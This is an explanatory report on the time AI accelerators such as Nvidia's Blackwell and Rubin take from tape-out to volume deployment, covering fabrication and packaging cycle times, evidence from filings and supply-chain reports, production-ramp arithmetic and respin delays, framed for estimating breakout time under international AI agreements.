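# How long new AI accelerators take to go from first silicon to volume deployment

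## Milestones between a finished chip design and a working cluster

An AI accelerator is a chip package built for the arithmetic that AI models need. Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD design most of the leading ones, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes the silicon for all four. Other companies supply the memory, and server makers assemble the parts into machines that data centers install by the thousand. How long this takes depends on where you start and stop counting. An engineer may count from the day the finished design went to the factory, an investor from the first sale, and a customer from delivery.

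People who design international agreements on AI want these numbers because manufacturing delay is part of what arms controllers call breakout time. If several states agree to limit how many accelerators they build, and one later withdraws and turns its chip factories over to making them, breakout time is how long the others have to notice and respond before the new clusters are running. Overestimating the delay would leave the remaining states with less warning than they planned for, while underestimating it may lead them to give up on an agreement that could have worked. Most of the available evidence comes from commercial launches, where companies choose dates and wording with investors and customers in mind.

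### What an accelerator package contains

A chip factory prints many copies of a circuit on a silicon wafer 300 millimeters across, then cuts the wafer into rectangles called dies. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates that each wafer yields dozens of usable accelerator dies. The printing machines can expose only a limited area at once, and large accelerators have reached that limit. Nvidia's Rubin generation, which began shipping in 2026, therefore joins two maximum-size logic dies, the dies that do the arithmetic, in one package.

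Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sit beside the logic dies and feed them data. Nvidia's H100 carried 80 gigabytes of HBM, and the later Rubin carries up to 288. TSMC joins logic and memory using CoWoS (Chip-on-Wafer-on-Substrate), which places them side by side on a thin connecting layer and mounts that layer on a substrate, the base that links the package to a circuit board. In the S version, the connecting layer is a single piece of silicon, while the L version has small silicon bridges only where neighboring dies need to exchange data. Mistakes at this stage are expensive because a failed package means scrapping its logic dies and memory too.

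Each accelerator package needs logic chips, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and advanced packaging, and the supply of the last two is tighter. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four big American designers used about 10 percent of TSMC's advanced logic capacity, but about 87 percent of its CoWoS packaging capacity and 90 percent of the world's HBM by value. A shortage of packaging or HBM can therefore limit accelerator output even when logic wafers are plentiful.

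A finished package also needs other hardware to be useful. Nvidia sells Rubin mainly as a rack-scale system, a cabinet that runs as one machine. Its NVL72 rack holds 72 Rubin GPUs (Nvidia's name for its accelerators) and 36 ordinary processors, along with switches and network chips. Nvidia designed six new chips for the platform, and a rack needs its switches and processors as much as its GPUs. Nvidia previously called the same rack NVL144 because it counted the two logic dies in each GPU package separately.

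### The milestones in order

Tape-out is when a design team hands its finished design to the factory. The next step is making the masks, plates that each carry the pattern for one layer of the chip. An advanced chip needs dozens. The factory then processes the first wafers layer by layer, and the first testable chips they yield are called first silicon. During bring-up, engineers power up these chips in a laboratory, run software on them and look for faults. A serious fault may force a respin, which adds delay because it requires changed masks and new wafers.

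Once the chips work well enough, the designer sends early units to customers for testing, which is called sampling. Volume production means continuous output for sale, but companies use the term for very different quantities, so a date for it is not very informative without a number. First shipment is when the first units for sale go out. Its date is ambiguous unless it specifies what shipped and from where, because an accelerator often ships twice, first as a package to a server maker and later inside a finished rack. The ramp is the period when output rises from the first units to the full rate.

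Installation means connecting the delivered machines to power, cooling and the network. Chips count as deployed only when their cluster starts its first training run, or its first real workload if it only serves users. Finished chips can wait a long time before they are deployed. Epoch AI cites a Reuters report that Nvidia had roughly 700,000 H200 chips in stock at the end of 2025, probably meant for Chinese customers once export approval came.

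In practice the steps overlap. To save time, a designer can order production wafers during bring-up and accept the loss if a fault turns up. Companies also buy memory early, and Epoch AI assumes that about half of Nvidia's GPU-related raw materials inventory is HBM waiting for assembly.

Few people see any of these events at first hand, and the group changes along the way.

| Milestone | Who sees it directly | What outsiders usually have to go on |
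|---|---|---|
| Tape-out | Designer, chip factory | An occasional announcement or leak |
| Mask making | Chip factory, mask maker | Almost nothing |
| First silicon | Designer, chip factory | A company statement that chips are back from the factory |
| Bring-up | Designer's engineers | Demonstrations, rumors of faults |
| Sampling | Designer, selected customers | Statements from either side |
| Volume production | Chip factory, memory and packaging suppliers | Supply-chain reports, inventories in company accounts |
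| First shipment | Designer, server makers, first customers | Earnings releases, customers' announcements |
| Ramp | Designer, suppliers, large customers | Quarterly revenue, analysts' unit estimates |
| Installation | Customer, building contractors | Satellite images of buildings, cooling plant and substations |
| First training run | Customer | The customer's word |

Satellite images are useful only near the end of this process. They can show that a data hall has a roof and working cooling equipment, but they cannot show the accelerators inside.

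### What "full production" meant in January 2026

On January 5, 2026, Nvidia (2026) launched Rubin and said it was "in full production," adding in the same sentence that partners' products would arrive in the second half of the year. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Launches Next-Generation Rubin AI Compute Platform at CES 2026* (2026) reported that the chips had come back from the factory and Nvidia's laboratories were bringing up systems, but no hardware was shipping and the production ramp would not begin until the second half.

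Nvidia confirmed sampling in February, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin*. By Nvidia's account, production came before sampling, the reverse of the usual order. A charitable reading is that wafers intended for sale had already entered the factory, but wafer processing starts long before output reaches the full rate.

Zuhair (2026), in *NVIDIA's 'Revolutionary' Rubin AI Chips Enter Full Production Well Ahead of Schedule*, took Nvidia's January statement about full production at face value and reported that Rubin was almost two quarters early, but it was not early. Nvidia began shipping the racks in the quarter that ran from late July to October 25, roughly seven to ten months after the January statement. GamesBeat, in *Nvidia Vera Rubin ramps into full production for fall launch* (2026), counted similar announcements in January, March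 and at the end of May.

### Nvidia's fiscal calendar

Most public figures for a ramp are quarterly revenues, and Nvidia's fiscal quarters do not match calendar quarters. Nvidia's *Form 10-Q* (2026), a quarterly report to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), says the fiscal year ends on the last Sunday in January. Each fiscal year is numbered by the calendar year in which it ends, so fiscal 2026 ended on January 25, 2026. The quarters of fiscal 2027 end on April 26, July 26 and October 25, 2026, and on January 31, 2027. A fourth quarter therefore covers November, December and most or all of January.

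Nvidia's fiscal quarters are easy to confuse with calendar quarters. In November 2026 Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the third quarter of fiscal 2027. The hardware site TechPowerUp reprinted the release under the headline *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion* (2026), which is correct by the ordinary calendar. Nvidia's third quarter of fiscal 2026 had ended a year earlier, with revenue of $57.0 billion.

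Quarters also vary in length. Nvidia's fiscal 2027 has 53 weeks, with the extra week in the fourth quarter. The company forecast revenue of $130.0 billion for that quarter, about 12 percent more than in the previous one. Revenue per week would rise only about 4 percent, so a ramp measured from quarterly totals would look much steeper than it was.

Quarterly reports also give only approximate dates. If Nvidia states that shipments began in the third quarter, the first rack could have shipped on any day in a 13-week period. Analysts add some imprecision when they match Nvidia's fiscal quarters to calendar quarters. Epoch AI assigns the unfinished chips on Nvidia's January balance sheet to the last quarter of 2025, and acknowledges that this may overstate 2025 production because the figure includes nearly four weeks of January.

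### How far to trust each kind of evidence

SEC filings are the most trustworthy source on money and dates, because false statements in them expose a company to legal liability. But quarterly filings are unaudited and seldom give chip counts. For example, Nvidia's inventories rose from $21.4 billion in late January 2026 to $25.8 billion in late April. The increase suggests that Nvidia was building up stock ahead of later sales, but the total does not separate Rubin parts from those of the previous generation, Blackwell.

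Earnings releases carry somewhat less legal weight. Nvidia "furnishes" them to the SEC instead of filing them. Nvidia's *Form 8-K* (2025) states that, as a result, the release and the finance chief's written commentary fall outside certain liability provisions of US securities law. General rules against fraud still apply. Earnings calls, in which analysts question executives, carry about the same weight, and they are sometimes the only place where a company gives figures for a ramp.

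Other company statements, such as product launches and keynote speeches, are better evidence of past events than of future ones. Nvidia ends its Rubin announcements with a notice that it will offer many of the products on a "when-and-if-available basis." Denials also need close reading. The analyst firm SemiAnalysis reported in 2026 that a larger rack for Rubin Ultra, a planned successor chip, had been delayed from 2027 to 2028. A spokesperson replied that Nvidia's roadmap was intact. Tom's Hardware pointed out that this neither confirmed nor denied the delay.

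Supply-chain reports come from journalists and analysts in touch with the makers of boards, servers and cooling parts. Those firms see orders well before investors see revenue. They also benefit from appearing busy, and readers often cannot tell which firm provided the information. In June 2026, *Supply chain dismisses Vera Rubin doubts, sees ramp from 3Q26* (Lee, 2026) reported that Nvidia's server suppliers expected an upswing from the third quarter. The suppliers were right, but one correct forecast is weak evidence that their next one will be.

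Analysts use models to estimate unit counts that companies do not publish. Epoch AI starts from estimated sales and works backward to the quarter in which the factory made the parts, assuming that each logic wafer was complete about ten weeks before the finished accelerator sold. Because this lag is an assumption, the model's results are not independent evidence of how long manufacturing takes.

The unit counts can also be uncertain. Google's inventory figures can't be used to count its TPU accelerators, so for early 2026 Epoch AI started with a forecast of $10.7 billion in quarterly AI chip revenue from Broadcom, Google's partner in making them. Epoch AI subtracted 40 percent for networking products, assigned 85 percent of the remainder to Google, and converted the resulting $5.46 billion into 441,000 TPUs, with a 90 percent confidence range of 261,000 to 628,000. A second source can reduce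 the uncertainty. When US export rules blocked sales of the H20, Nvidia's chip for China, the company wrote off $1.9 billion of inventory. Epoch AI calculated that this represented 600,000 to 700,000 chips, and independent reports gave the same range.

The most physical evidence comes from teardowns, in which specialists open a chip's package and examine the dies. This can reveal who made the logic and the memory, and by what process. Such evidence is hard to fake, and it matters most when a manufacturer has reason to hide its suppliers. But teardowns come late, because someone outside the company must first obtain the chip, and they don't show how many chips exist.

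### Three intervals to compare

Analysts can compare accelerators using three intervals. One is the time from tape-out to first shipment, which covers mask-making, the first wafers, bring-up, any respin and sampling. Few designers announce a tape-out, so the starting date is often missing. Analysts can count from first silicon instead, but that leaves out the time spent making masks and processing the first wafers.

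The ramp is the period from first shipment to high volume. High volume has no natural threshold, so each case needs a stated figure, perhaps units per quarter or a share of the company's data center revenue.

The stage from delivery to working cluster starts when hardware arrives at a site and ends when the accelerators are running real workloads. Its length depends heavily on whether the building's power and cooling are ready, so the same chip model can take very different amounts of time at different sites.

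The time to a first working cluster is not the sum of the three. The first customer may already be training models while the factory is still early in its production ramp, and a buyer of a chip that is in mass production and in stock waits only for delivery and installation.

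## How long fabrication, packaging and assembly take

Once its design works, an accelerator takes roughly half a year to go from the start of its logic wafer to the sale of the finished package. Building servers and racks takes additional time. The half-year estimate assumes that the chip has no faults, the factory already has its machines and the memory arrives on time. Companies seldom publish how long individual stages take, and several widely repeated figures are older than they appear.

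### Masks and wafer processing

Mask preparation begins with software that computes which mask shapes will print the intended pattern, because light distorts features as small as those on a leading-edge chip. A mask maker then writes the physical masks. There is no good public figure for how long a full set takes. The step happens once per design, so a factory that has made a chip before can start new wafers without repeating it.

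Wafers travel through the factory in lots of up to 25. For each layer, machines coat the wafers with a light-sensitive film, expose them through a mask, etch away material or add some, clean the surface and inspect the result. The total can reach 1,400 steps, according to *Chipmakers Are Ramping Up Production to Address Semiconductor Shortage*, which Yinug wrote for the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) in 2021.

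Because fabrication repeats similar steps for each mask layer, engineers measure a factory's speed in days per layer. ECIA's *Understanding Lead Times*, a guide for buyers of electronic components, gives an average of 1 to 1.5 days per layer and puts the most powerful processors at more than 100 layers. A wafer with 100 layers would take 100 to 150 days, or about 14 to 21 weeks.

ECIA's guide repeats numbers that Robert Leachman of the University of California, Berkeley gave in a 2017 interview. An article on the engineering site EmbeddedRelated quotes the same interview alongside other estimates, and says the upper part of a range of one to two days per layer is more likely, which would lengthen the estimated fabrication time. Leachman's count of 100 layers for a 5-nanometer chip assumed that factories would not use extreme ultraviolet light, which can print in one exposure a pattern that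 older machines build up from several masks. TSMC does use it at 5 nanometers, so real chips should need fewer layers, which would shorten the estimate.

The SIA's own durations also date from 2021. Yinug gave 12 weeks for an average wafer and 14 to 20 weeks for advanced processes. More recently, Rapidus, a Japanese company that plans to mass-produce 2-nanometer chips from 2027, put the typical time for such wafers at 120 days, or about 17 weeks (van Gerven, 2025, *Rapidus bets on ultra-fast cycle time at 2nm*). Rapidus wants to win customers by being faster than TSMC, so it gains from making the usual wait look long. Its figure is also for a newer process than the 3- and 5-nanometer ones used in the leading accelerators of 2025. Still, 17 weeks is in the middle of the SIA's range for advanced processes and is a reasonable working number.

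TSMC's inventory, which includes the unfinished wafers on its production lines, offers a weaker check on cycle time. *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) gave the figure as 87 days, or about 12 weeks, up from 80 days a quarter earlier, mainly because of the ramp of the company's 2-nanometer process. This is not a direct measure of cycle time, because it mixes old and new processes, includes raw materials, and values a half-finished wafer only at the money spent on it so far.

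### From finished wafer to rack

After processing, the factory probes each die to find which ones work, then saws the wafer apart and discards the failures. Epoch AI estimates one to four weeks for this stage and about eight weeks for the CoWoS packaging, final assembly and testing that follow. Guides to ordinary chips give similar or slightly shorter times for packaging and testing, about six weeks in Yinug's and four to eight in ECIA's.

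HBM must be ready when packaging starts. Memory companies make it while TSMC makes the logic, so it adds no delay if they begin early enough. However, memory can compete with accelerators for the same scarce wafers. TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) lists HBM base dies, the bottom dies of the memory stacks, among the products that use its 3-nanometer process.

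Server makers then mount the packages on circuit boards, build the boards into servers, and install the servers in racks with switches, cables and cooling. They also have to test each rack as a whole. Epoch AI's estimates end before these steps, and reliable public figures for how long the work takes are hard to find.

Culpium's *TSMC's N2 Node is Almost Booked Out for the Next Two Years* put TSMC's combined fabrication and packaging time in early 2026 at about four to six months, or roughly 17 to 26 weeks.

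| Stage | Duration | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Mask preparation | No good public figure | |
| Wafer processing | About 17 weeks (2-nanometer chips) | Rapidus, reported by van Gerven, 2025 |
| Wafer processing, older figure | 14–20 weeks (advanced processes) | Yinug, 2021 |
| Wafer test and dicing | 1–4 weeks | Epoch AI, 2026 |
| CoWoS packaging, final assembly and test | About 8 weeks | Epoch AI, 2026 |
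| All fabrication and packaging at TSMC | 17–26 weeks | Culpium, 2026 |
| Board, server and rack assembly | No good public figure | |

These are cycle times, which measure how long the work takes once it starts. A customer's lead time runs from order to delivery and can be much longer. Culpium reported that TSMC's customers had to commit to capacity about six months before manufacturing began, and so up to 12 months before they received chips. Wccftech's *JPMorgan's Big NVIDIA Update* quoted lead times of "quarters, not months" for Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra accelerators. Waits that long are mostly due to other orders ahead in line.

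Restarting a product line can also take longer than the cycle time. In July 2025, after the US government allowed Nvidia to resume selling its H20 chip in China, chief executive Jensen Huang said restarting the supply chain would take nine months, according to TrendForce's *NVIDIA Reportedly Adds 300K H20 Orders on China Demand Surge* (2025). None of that time was for design or debugging, because Nvidia had already designed the H20 and sold it in volume. A Reuters story carried by Dunya News reported that TSMC had moved the H20's production lines to other chips.

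Nine months is 39 weeks, at least 13 weeks longer than Culpium's range. The extra time was presumably for finding production slots and buying memory and other materials. Huang may also have been encouraging buyers to order, since he said production would resume only once Nvidia had enough orders. Later that month, Nvidia ordered 300,000 more H20s from TSMC, according to a Reuters report cited by TrendForce.

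### Overlapping lags in Epoch AI's estimates

Epoch AI's 2026 model pairs its ten-week lag for logic wafers with lags for memory and packaging, all counted backward from the date of sale:

| Component | Event | Weeks before sale | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | The wafer is complete | 10 | 8–14 |
| HBM | The memory is committed to a package | 8 | 8–16 |
| CoWoS | The chip enters the packaging line | 8 | 6–10 |

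The three lags overlap, so their sum of 26 weeks is not a manufacturing time, though it looks like a plausible one. For a typical accelerator sold on June 30, the logic wafer was complete around April 21. Testing and dicing took about two weeks, and the logic dies and memory entered packaging together in early May. The memory and packaging lags therefore cover the same eight weeks, which are also the last eight of the ten weeks for logic.

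The processing time before the logic wafer was complete does need to be added. If that took 17 weeks, the total from wafer start to sale is 27 weeks. Adding the SIA's 14 to 20 weeks to Epoch AI's 8 to 14 gives a range of 22 to 34 weeks. This is somewhat longer than Culpium's 17 to 26 weeks, perhaps because a finished chip can wait in stock before it is sold.

Epoch AI took these lags from general industry sources, including work by the SIA and the consultancy BCG, so their agreement with the SIA's figures is not strong confirmation. The lags are more useful for interpreting quarterly sales. If sales are spread evenly over a 13-week quarter, a ten-week lag places 10/13, or 77 percent, of the logic wafers in the previous quarter. The factory started most of those wafers even earlier, about two quarters before the sale. A jump in accelerator revenue therefore reflects decisions made at least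 half a year earlier.

### Why wafers spend so long waiting

Wafers spend most of their time in the factory waiting for machines. EmbeddedRelated's article explains why this is hard to avoid. Each lot of wafers returns to the same kinds of machine repeatedly as it gains layers, so new lots compete with nearly finished ones. Some machines handle one wafer at a time, while furnaces take several lots together and may wait for a full load. Other machines need a setup change between products. When a machine breaks down, lots pile up in front of it and later reach the next machines together.

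Waiting time grows quickly as a factory approaches full use. In the simplest textbook queue, with one machine and random arrivals and processing times, the average time from arrival to completion is the average processing time divided by 1 − u, where u is the share of time the machine is busy. A job therefore takes on average twice its processing time at 50 percent use, five times at 80 percent, and twenty times at 95 percent. Chip factories do better because they have several machines of each type and control when lots start, but their waiting times also rise steeply near full use. According to Yinug, factories typically ran above 80 percent of capacity when demand was high, and some reached 90 to 100 percent.

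EmbeddedRelated illustrates the effect with a simulated picture factory. Its machines and conveyor belts should have finished each picture in 94 minutes, but irregular timing and maintenance raised this to 123.5 minutes.

A manager could shorten the wait by starting fewer wafers, but machines that cost millions of dollars each would then stand idle more often, and the factory would earn less from them. Chipmakers accept long cycle times in return for more output, particularly during a shortage. In 2026 SemiAnalysis' *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* named TSMC's 3-nanometer wafer capacity as one of the biggest constraints on AI computing, perhaps the biggest. The year before, packaging and memory had been scarcer than logic.

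### Priority lots

A customer in a hurry can pay for a hot lot, which goes to the front of the queue at each machine. Rapidus, which has not yet reached volume production, is aiming for 50 days for a normal 2-nanometer lot and 15 for a hot lot, van Gerven reported. According to Converge Digest (2025), Rapidus had working 2-nanometer transistors 12 days after the first lot entered its new factory. But test transistors need far fewer layers than a complete processor, and a nearly empty factory has no queues.

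The price of priority production at TSMC seems to have risen. In July 2024, DIGITIMES reported that Chinese customers were willing to pay 40 percent extra for "super hot runs." In January 2026, GizChina reported an analysis by Gokul Hariharan of JPMorgan in which customers accepted a premium of up to 100 percent. *TSMC's Chip Demand Is So Gigantic That Customers Are Willing to Pay* (Zuhair) is based on the same analysis. Both figures are secondhand and may not describe the same service. According to Culpium, paying extra doesn't guarantee a place.

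Moving one lot forward delays other customers' lots. If a tenth of a factory's lots finish 45 days sooner by skipping queues, and the machines get through the same amount of work as before, the remaining lots finish five days later on average. The actual delay is usually longer, since staff may hold a machine idle for an approaching priority lot or run a furnace half empty. As more lots get priority, each saves less time, and none saves any if they all have it.

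Whether a factory can rush a large order therefore depends on the factory's size. Suppose each accelerator needs two logic dies and a wafer yields 40 good ones. Then 100,000 accelerators need 5,000 wafers, or 200 full lots. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC completed about 976,000 wafers on its 3- and 5-nanometer processes in the last quarter of 2025, or about 75,000 a week. The order would be about 7 percent of one week's output, so TSMC could rush it without much disruption. At a factory that completes 1,000 such wafers a week, the same order would take up five weeks of production, and most of its lots would have to wait for others in the same order. Rushing the wafers also doesn't shorten the eight weeks of packaging that follow.

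Rapidus also hopes to shorten the normal wait by processing every wafer singly instead of in batches, so that a wafer doesn't have to wait for others to fill a furnace. But Tom's Hardware's *Japanese chipmaker Rapidus begins test production of 2nm circuits* points out that some machines process fewer wafers this way, that the equipment is more expensive, and that production cycles could even become longer. It is not yet known whether Rapidus can keep to 50 days with a full factory.

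### What AI has sped up

AI and faster computing have shortened the work done before a wafer enters the factory much more than the work done in the factory. *Between Spark and Silicon* (Wang, 2026) collects industry reports on both. Nvidia, TSMC and the design-software company Synopsys reported making certain mask calculations 40 to 60 times faster by moving them to GPUs and using new methods. Faster calculations do not speed up the machines that print the mask's pattern on every wafer.

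The reported gains in chip design are also large. Synopsys announced up to a 50-fold speedup in producing and checking the code that describes a circuit, and Cadence described a checking process that fell from five weeks to less than a day. Both companies sell the tools involved, and their results cover selected tasks. Faster design also helps only with new chips, because a company or government that wants more copies of an existing accelerator has no design work left to do.

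Wang cites a 2026 industry analysis that found AI raised the throughput of factory equipment by about 3 to 5 percent in selected uses. SemiWiki reports that TSMC uses AI to schedule production, adjust process settings and reduce downtime, which has raised output and shortened cycle times. There may be room to shorten testing too. Wang describes a study at the chipmaker NXP that proposed dropping 42 to 74 percent of the test items for some devices. Testing time would not necessarily fall by the same proportion, because some tests take much longer than others.

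Much of wafer processing is slow for physical reasons. Furnaces need time to heat wafers, films need time to grow, and each layer must be in place before the next is added. Better scheduling can reduce the waiting between steps, which makes up most of the cycle time. But if factories are already near full capacity, managers can instead use an efficiency gain to start more wafers, which raises output but leaves the wait about as long.

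Wang modeled how faster design and verification could shorten a hypothetical custom-chip project, from specification to a tested device. Fabrication and assembly make up 20 percent of the original schedule. In Wang's central scenario for 2027 to 2031, design becomes four times faster and verification twice as fast, but fabrication and assembly become only 3 percent faster. The project becomes 32 percent shorter, and the share of fabrication and assembly rises to about 29 percent because they speed up much less than the other work. The inputs are assumptions, not forecasts.

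New factories take longer still. In July 2026 TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, told analysts that it takes five to seven years to develop a new process, build capacity for it and reach high volume. Adding a factory for an existing process is faster. TSMC said in April 2026 that it had finished construction of its second Arizona factory and would begin volume production of 3-nanometer chips there in the second half of 2027, at least 14 months after the announcement. It was also converting 5-nanometer machines in Taiwan to make 3-nanometer chips, which avoids the wait for a building but leaves less capacity for other chips.

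### Latency and throughput

Latency is the time one chip takes to pass through the production line, while throughput is the number of chips that leave the line each week. Raising throughput by 10 percent does not make the first chip arrive 10 percent sooner, and a hot lot, which is a batch given priority on the line, can arrive months early without increasing the factory's weekly output.

Suppose that a line starts empty. Nothing comes out for L weeks, and after that r chips come out each week. The time to get N chips is then:

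T = L + N/r

We assume L is 30 weeks: 17 for wafer processing, ten from finished wafer to sale, and three for server and rack assembly. The three weeks for assembly are a guess. The total excludes making the masks and installation in a data center. At a steady 10,000 chips a week, 100,000 chips take 30 + 10 = 40 weeks.

New production rarely starts at its full rate. If weekly output instead starts near zero and grows by a chips each week, it reaches at after t weeks. Total output is the area of a triangle with base t and height at, or at²/2. Setting this equal to N and solving for t gives:

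T = L + √(2N/a)

If weekly output grows by 1,000 chips each week, 100,000 chips take about 30 + 14 = 44 weeks. Weekly output reaches about 14,000 by the end, more than in the steady case, but the slow start adds about four weeks.

Which case is faster depends on the size of the order:

| Chips needed | Steady output of 10,000 a week | Output growing by 1,000 a week each week |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 31 weeks | About 34 weeks |
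| 100,000 | 40 weeks | About 44 weeks |
| 1,000,000 | 130 weeks | About 75 weeks |

Latency accounts for almost all of the time needed to make 10,000 chips. Throughput matters much more for a million chips, which the growing line finishes more than a year sooner than the other line. The growing line catches up with the other at 200,000 chips, after 50 weeks.

Output eventually stops growing because a factory runs short of machines, memory or packaging. CoWoS capacity grew rapidly in 2024 and 2025, but at any given time it limits output. If output grows steadily to a maximum of R chips a week and then stays there, an order large enough to outlast the growth period takes L + N/R + R/(2a) weeks. The last term, half the length of the growth period, is the delay compared with starting at full speed. If output takes 20 weeks to reach a maximum of 20,000 chips a week, that delay is ten weeks, and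 a million chips take 30 + 50 + 10 = 90 weeks. Faults that force a respin would lengthen this by delaying the first good chips, as would a low yield by reducing how many come out each week.

The same arithmetic applies to proposals to speed up production. A 5 percent gain in throughput, the top of the range Wang cites for individual tools, would shorten the steady 40-week example by only half a week even if achieved along the whole line. Cutting wafer processing from 120 days to Rapidus's 50 would save ten weeks. But if processing wafers one at a time also halved weekly output, the order would still take 40 weeks (20 + 20).

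The formulas assume an empty production line, so they do not suit a producer that is already shipping. A line that takes 30 weeks to make a chip and finishes 10,000 chips a week holds about 300,000 unfinished chips, and the next 10,000 arrive next week. The full delay applies only to extra output, or to a product that the factory has stopped making, as with the H20.

Many chipmakers also keep a die bank, a stock of finished wafers waiting for packaging, so they can fill orders without waiting for new wafers to be processed. For an accelerator, a die bank would cut about 17 of the 30 weeks if enough HBM and packaging capacity were available. At 10,000 chips a week, the first 100,000 would then take 23 weeks instead of 40.

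## Faults found after first silicon and the Blackwell delay

The half-year estimate for making an accelerator assumes that the design works. Most new designs have faults, and engineers find some of them only once they have chips to test. Blackwell, the Nvidia generation between Hopper (the H100 and H200) and Rubin, is a well-documented recent case. Nvidia announced Blackwell in March 2024, changed its masks that summer because too few chips were usable, and scheduled production shipments for the quarter that started on October 28. Most outside estimates put the delay at about three months.

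### What engineers look for during bring-up

When the first chips arrive, engineers power them up cautiously and check that they draw roughly the expected current. They then test the clocks, load basic software, and try the connections to memory and to other chips. If those work, they run real programs for long periods at different voltages and temperatures, because some faults appear only when a chip is hot or when many of its circuits switch at once. They also count how many chips work, because a design that works as intended can still fail commercially if most copies are defective.

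Engineers simulate a design extensively before tape-out, but simulation doesn't catch every fault. Siemens EDA's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* describes designs in which every block passes its own tests and the software starts up on an emulator (a machine that imitates the chip), yet the finished product fails. These failures come from interactions between firmware, workloads and power use, which different teams often check separately. Bring-up is the first time everything runs together on the real hardware.

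Engineers can work around some faults by changing software, switching off part of the chip or lowering its clock speed. The rest need a respin.

### Metal-layer and full respins

A chip has its transistors at the bottom and many layers of metal wiring above them. A metal-layer respin changes only the wiring. A full respin changes the transistors, which according to Siemens means changing the wiring above them too.

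Eternal Learning's *Metal ECO flow*, a page of notes on chip design, puts a metal-layer change at two to four new masks, compared with around 100 for a full respin. The number of masks mostly affects the cost, while the time depends more on how deep the lowest changed layer is, because the factory has to process that layer and every layer above it.

Designers can prepare for faults found after first silicon by having the factory stop some wafers partway. In a comment on SemiAnalysis, a reader who describes working on several chip teams says metal-layer respins are usually quicker because many wafers are waiting at the step just before the wiring begins, so the new wiring can go onto existing transistors. The same reader thinks a full respin on an advanced process costs nearly as much as a new set of masks.

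| | Metal-layer respin | Full respin |
|---|---|---|
| New masks | Usually 2–4 | Around 100 |
| Wafers | Can use wafers stopped before the changed layer | Must start from blank wafers |
| Remaining wafer processing | About 7–11 weeks | About 14–21 weeks |
| Testing and packaging | About 10 weeks | About 10 weeks |
| Total once the masks are ready | About 17–21 weeks | About 24–31 weeks |

The processing times are calculated from ECIA's average of 1 to 1.5 days per layer, assuming a 100-layer chip in which half the layers are wiring. If only the top ten layers changed, and wafers had been held just before those layers were added, processing would take about two weeks and the total would be about 12 weeks. All of these figures exclude the time needed to find the fault, design the fix and make the masks.

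Wafers already processed past the changed layer keep the old pattern. The designer can sell the working chips from these wafers but has to write off the rest.

A respin delays a product only if the schedule left no room for it. Aycinena (2014) quoted Intel engineer Ashu Bakhle, who considered one or two full revisions and a couple of metal-layer revisions economically desirable. A Synopsys executive said in Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets* that some large chipmakers now plan for as many as four respins.

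Repeated respins can take years. Intel first powered on its Ice Lake server chip in December 2018 and launched it in April 2021, 28 months later. SemiAnalysis reported that the chip needed many respins, and blamed Intel's methods for checking its designs.

### How often first silicon succeeds

The base rate for first-silicon success usually comes from a survey that Siemens EDA, a maker of chip-design software, has sponsored since 2007. In the 2024 edition, 14 percent of chip projects achieved it, meaning the first version was correct and ready to manufacture. The company's *IC/ASIC Functional Verification Trend Report* called this the lowest rate in two decades. Harry Foster, chief verification scientist at Siemens EDA, told Semiconductor Engineering that the rate had historically been around 30 percent and was 24 percent in the previous survey. He also said 75 percent of projects were behind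 schedule, up from about two-thirds.

These figures are weaker evidence than they look because, as Wang points out, respondents reported their own results and a vendor paid for the study. Wilson Research Group carried out the survey, but Siemens EDA wrote the questions and analyzed the answers. Siemens sells tools for catching faults before tape-out, so it benefits if chip designers think faults are common. The 14 percent figure also covers chips of all kinds, many of which have little in common with an AI accelerator.

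The decline from 24 to 14 percent is especially doubtful because the survey recruited its participants differently in 2024. Siemens EDA's *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* says that earlier editions recruited from industry lists, and that from 2024 a sample provider supplied qualified participants. It warns against exact comparisons across the change. The 2024 trend report had said the sample came from industry lists, so the company's two accounts conflict.

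The next survey, Siemens EDA's *The 2026 Functional Verification Study*, used the same recruitment method as in 2024 and found an even lower rate of first-silicon success, at 5 percent of respondents on chip projects. Siemens EDA counted 320 such respondents, so 5 percent is about 16 people. People working on processors, GPUs and AI accelerators were particularly well represented, which makes the survey more relevant to accelerators than a sample of ordinary chips would be. This may also explain some of the decline, though Foster cautions against attributing it to any single cause.

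Cloud companies may have more trouble than established chipmakers. Siemens EDA's *Why First-Silicon Success Is Getting Harder for System Companies* reports that the decline in first-silicon success is especially pronounced among companies that used to buy chips and now design their own, including the largest cloud providers.

A planner should therefore expect a new accelerator to need at least one respin. The survey's success rate can't be used to estimate how long the delay will be, because a wiring change that adds a few weeks and a problem like Ice Lake's both count as failures at first silicon.

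### Blackwell from tape-out to production

Nvidia announced the B100, B200 and GB200 in March 2024, as CRN's *Nvidia Reveals Next-Gen Blackwell GPUs, Promised To 'Unlock Breakthroughs' In GenAI* reported. The GB200 combines two Blackwell GPUs with one CPU, and Nvidia sells it mainly in liquid-cooled NVL72 racks.

The tape-out date has to be inferred. Nvidia shipped samples to customers in its second fiscal quarter, which ran from April 29 to July 28, 2024. If production took the normal time of about 27 weeks from wafer start to finished accelerator, the wafers for those samples entered the factory between late October 2023 and late January 2024, and the masks had to be ready by then. A tape-out in the last months of 2023 fits best, although priority lots would allow one in early 2024.

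In May 2024 Huang told analysts that Blackwell was in full production. According to a later Quartz article, he said on the same earnings call that shipping would start in the second quarter. Samples shipped that quarter, but production shipments began at least five months after he spoke. Nvidia said in January 2026 that Rubin was in full production, again long before customers could buy the product in quantity.

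At the Siggraph conference that summer, Huang said Nvidia was sending engineering samples all over the world that week, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia to deliver Blackwell engineering samples this week*. Within days, the technology publication The Information reported a design flaw. Wong (2024) summarized the report in *Nvidia's upcoming AI chips reportedly face delay of 3 months or more*, writing that Nvidia had told Microsoft about a delay that week and that large shipments were unlikely before the first quarter of 2025.

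Nvidia replied that production was on track to ramp in the second half of 2024. This did not contradict the report, since a small ramp beginning in November would fall within that period.

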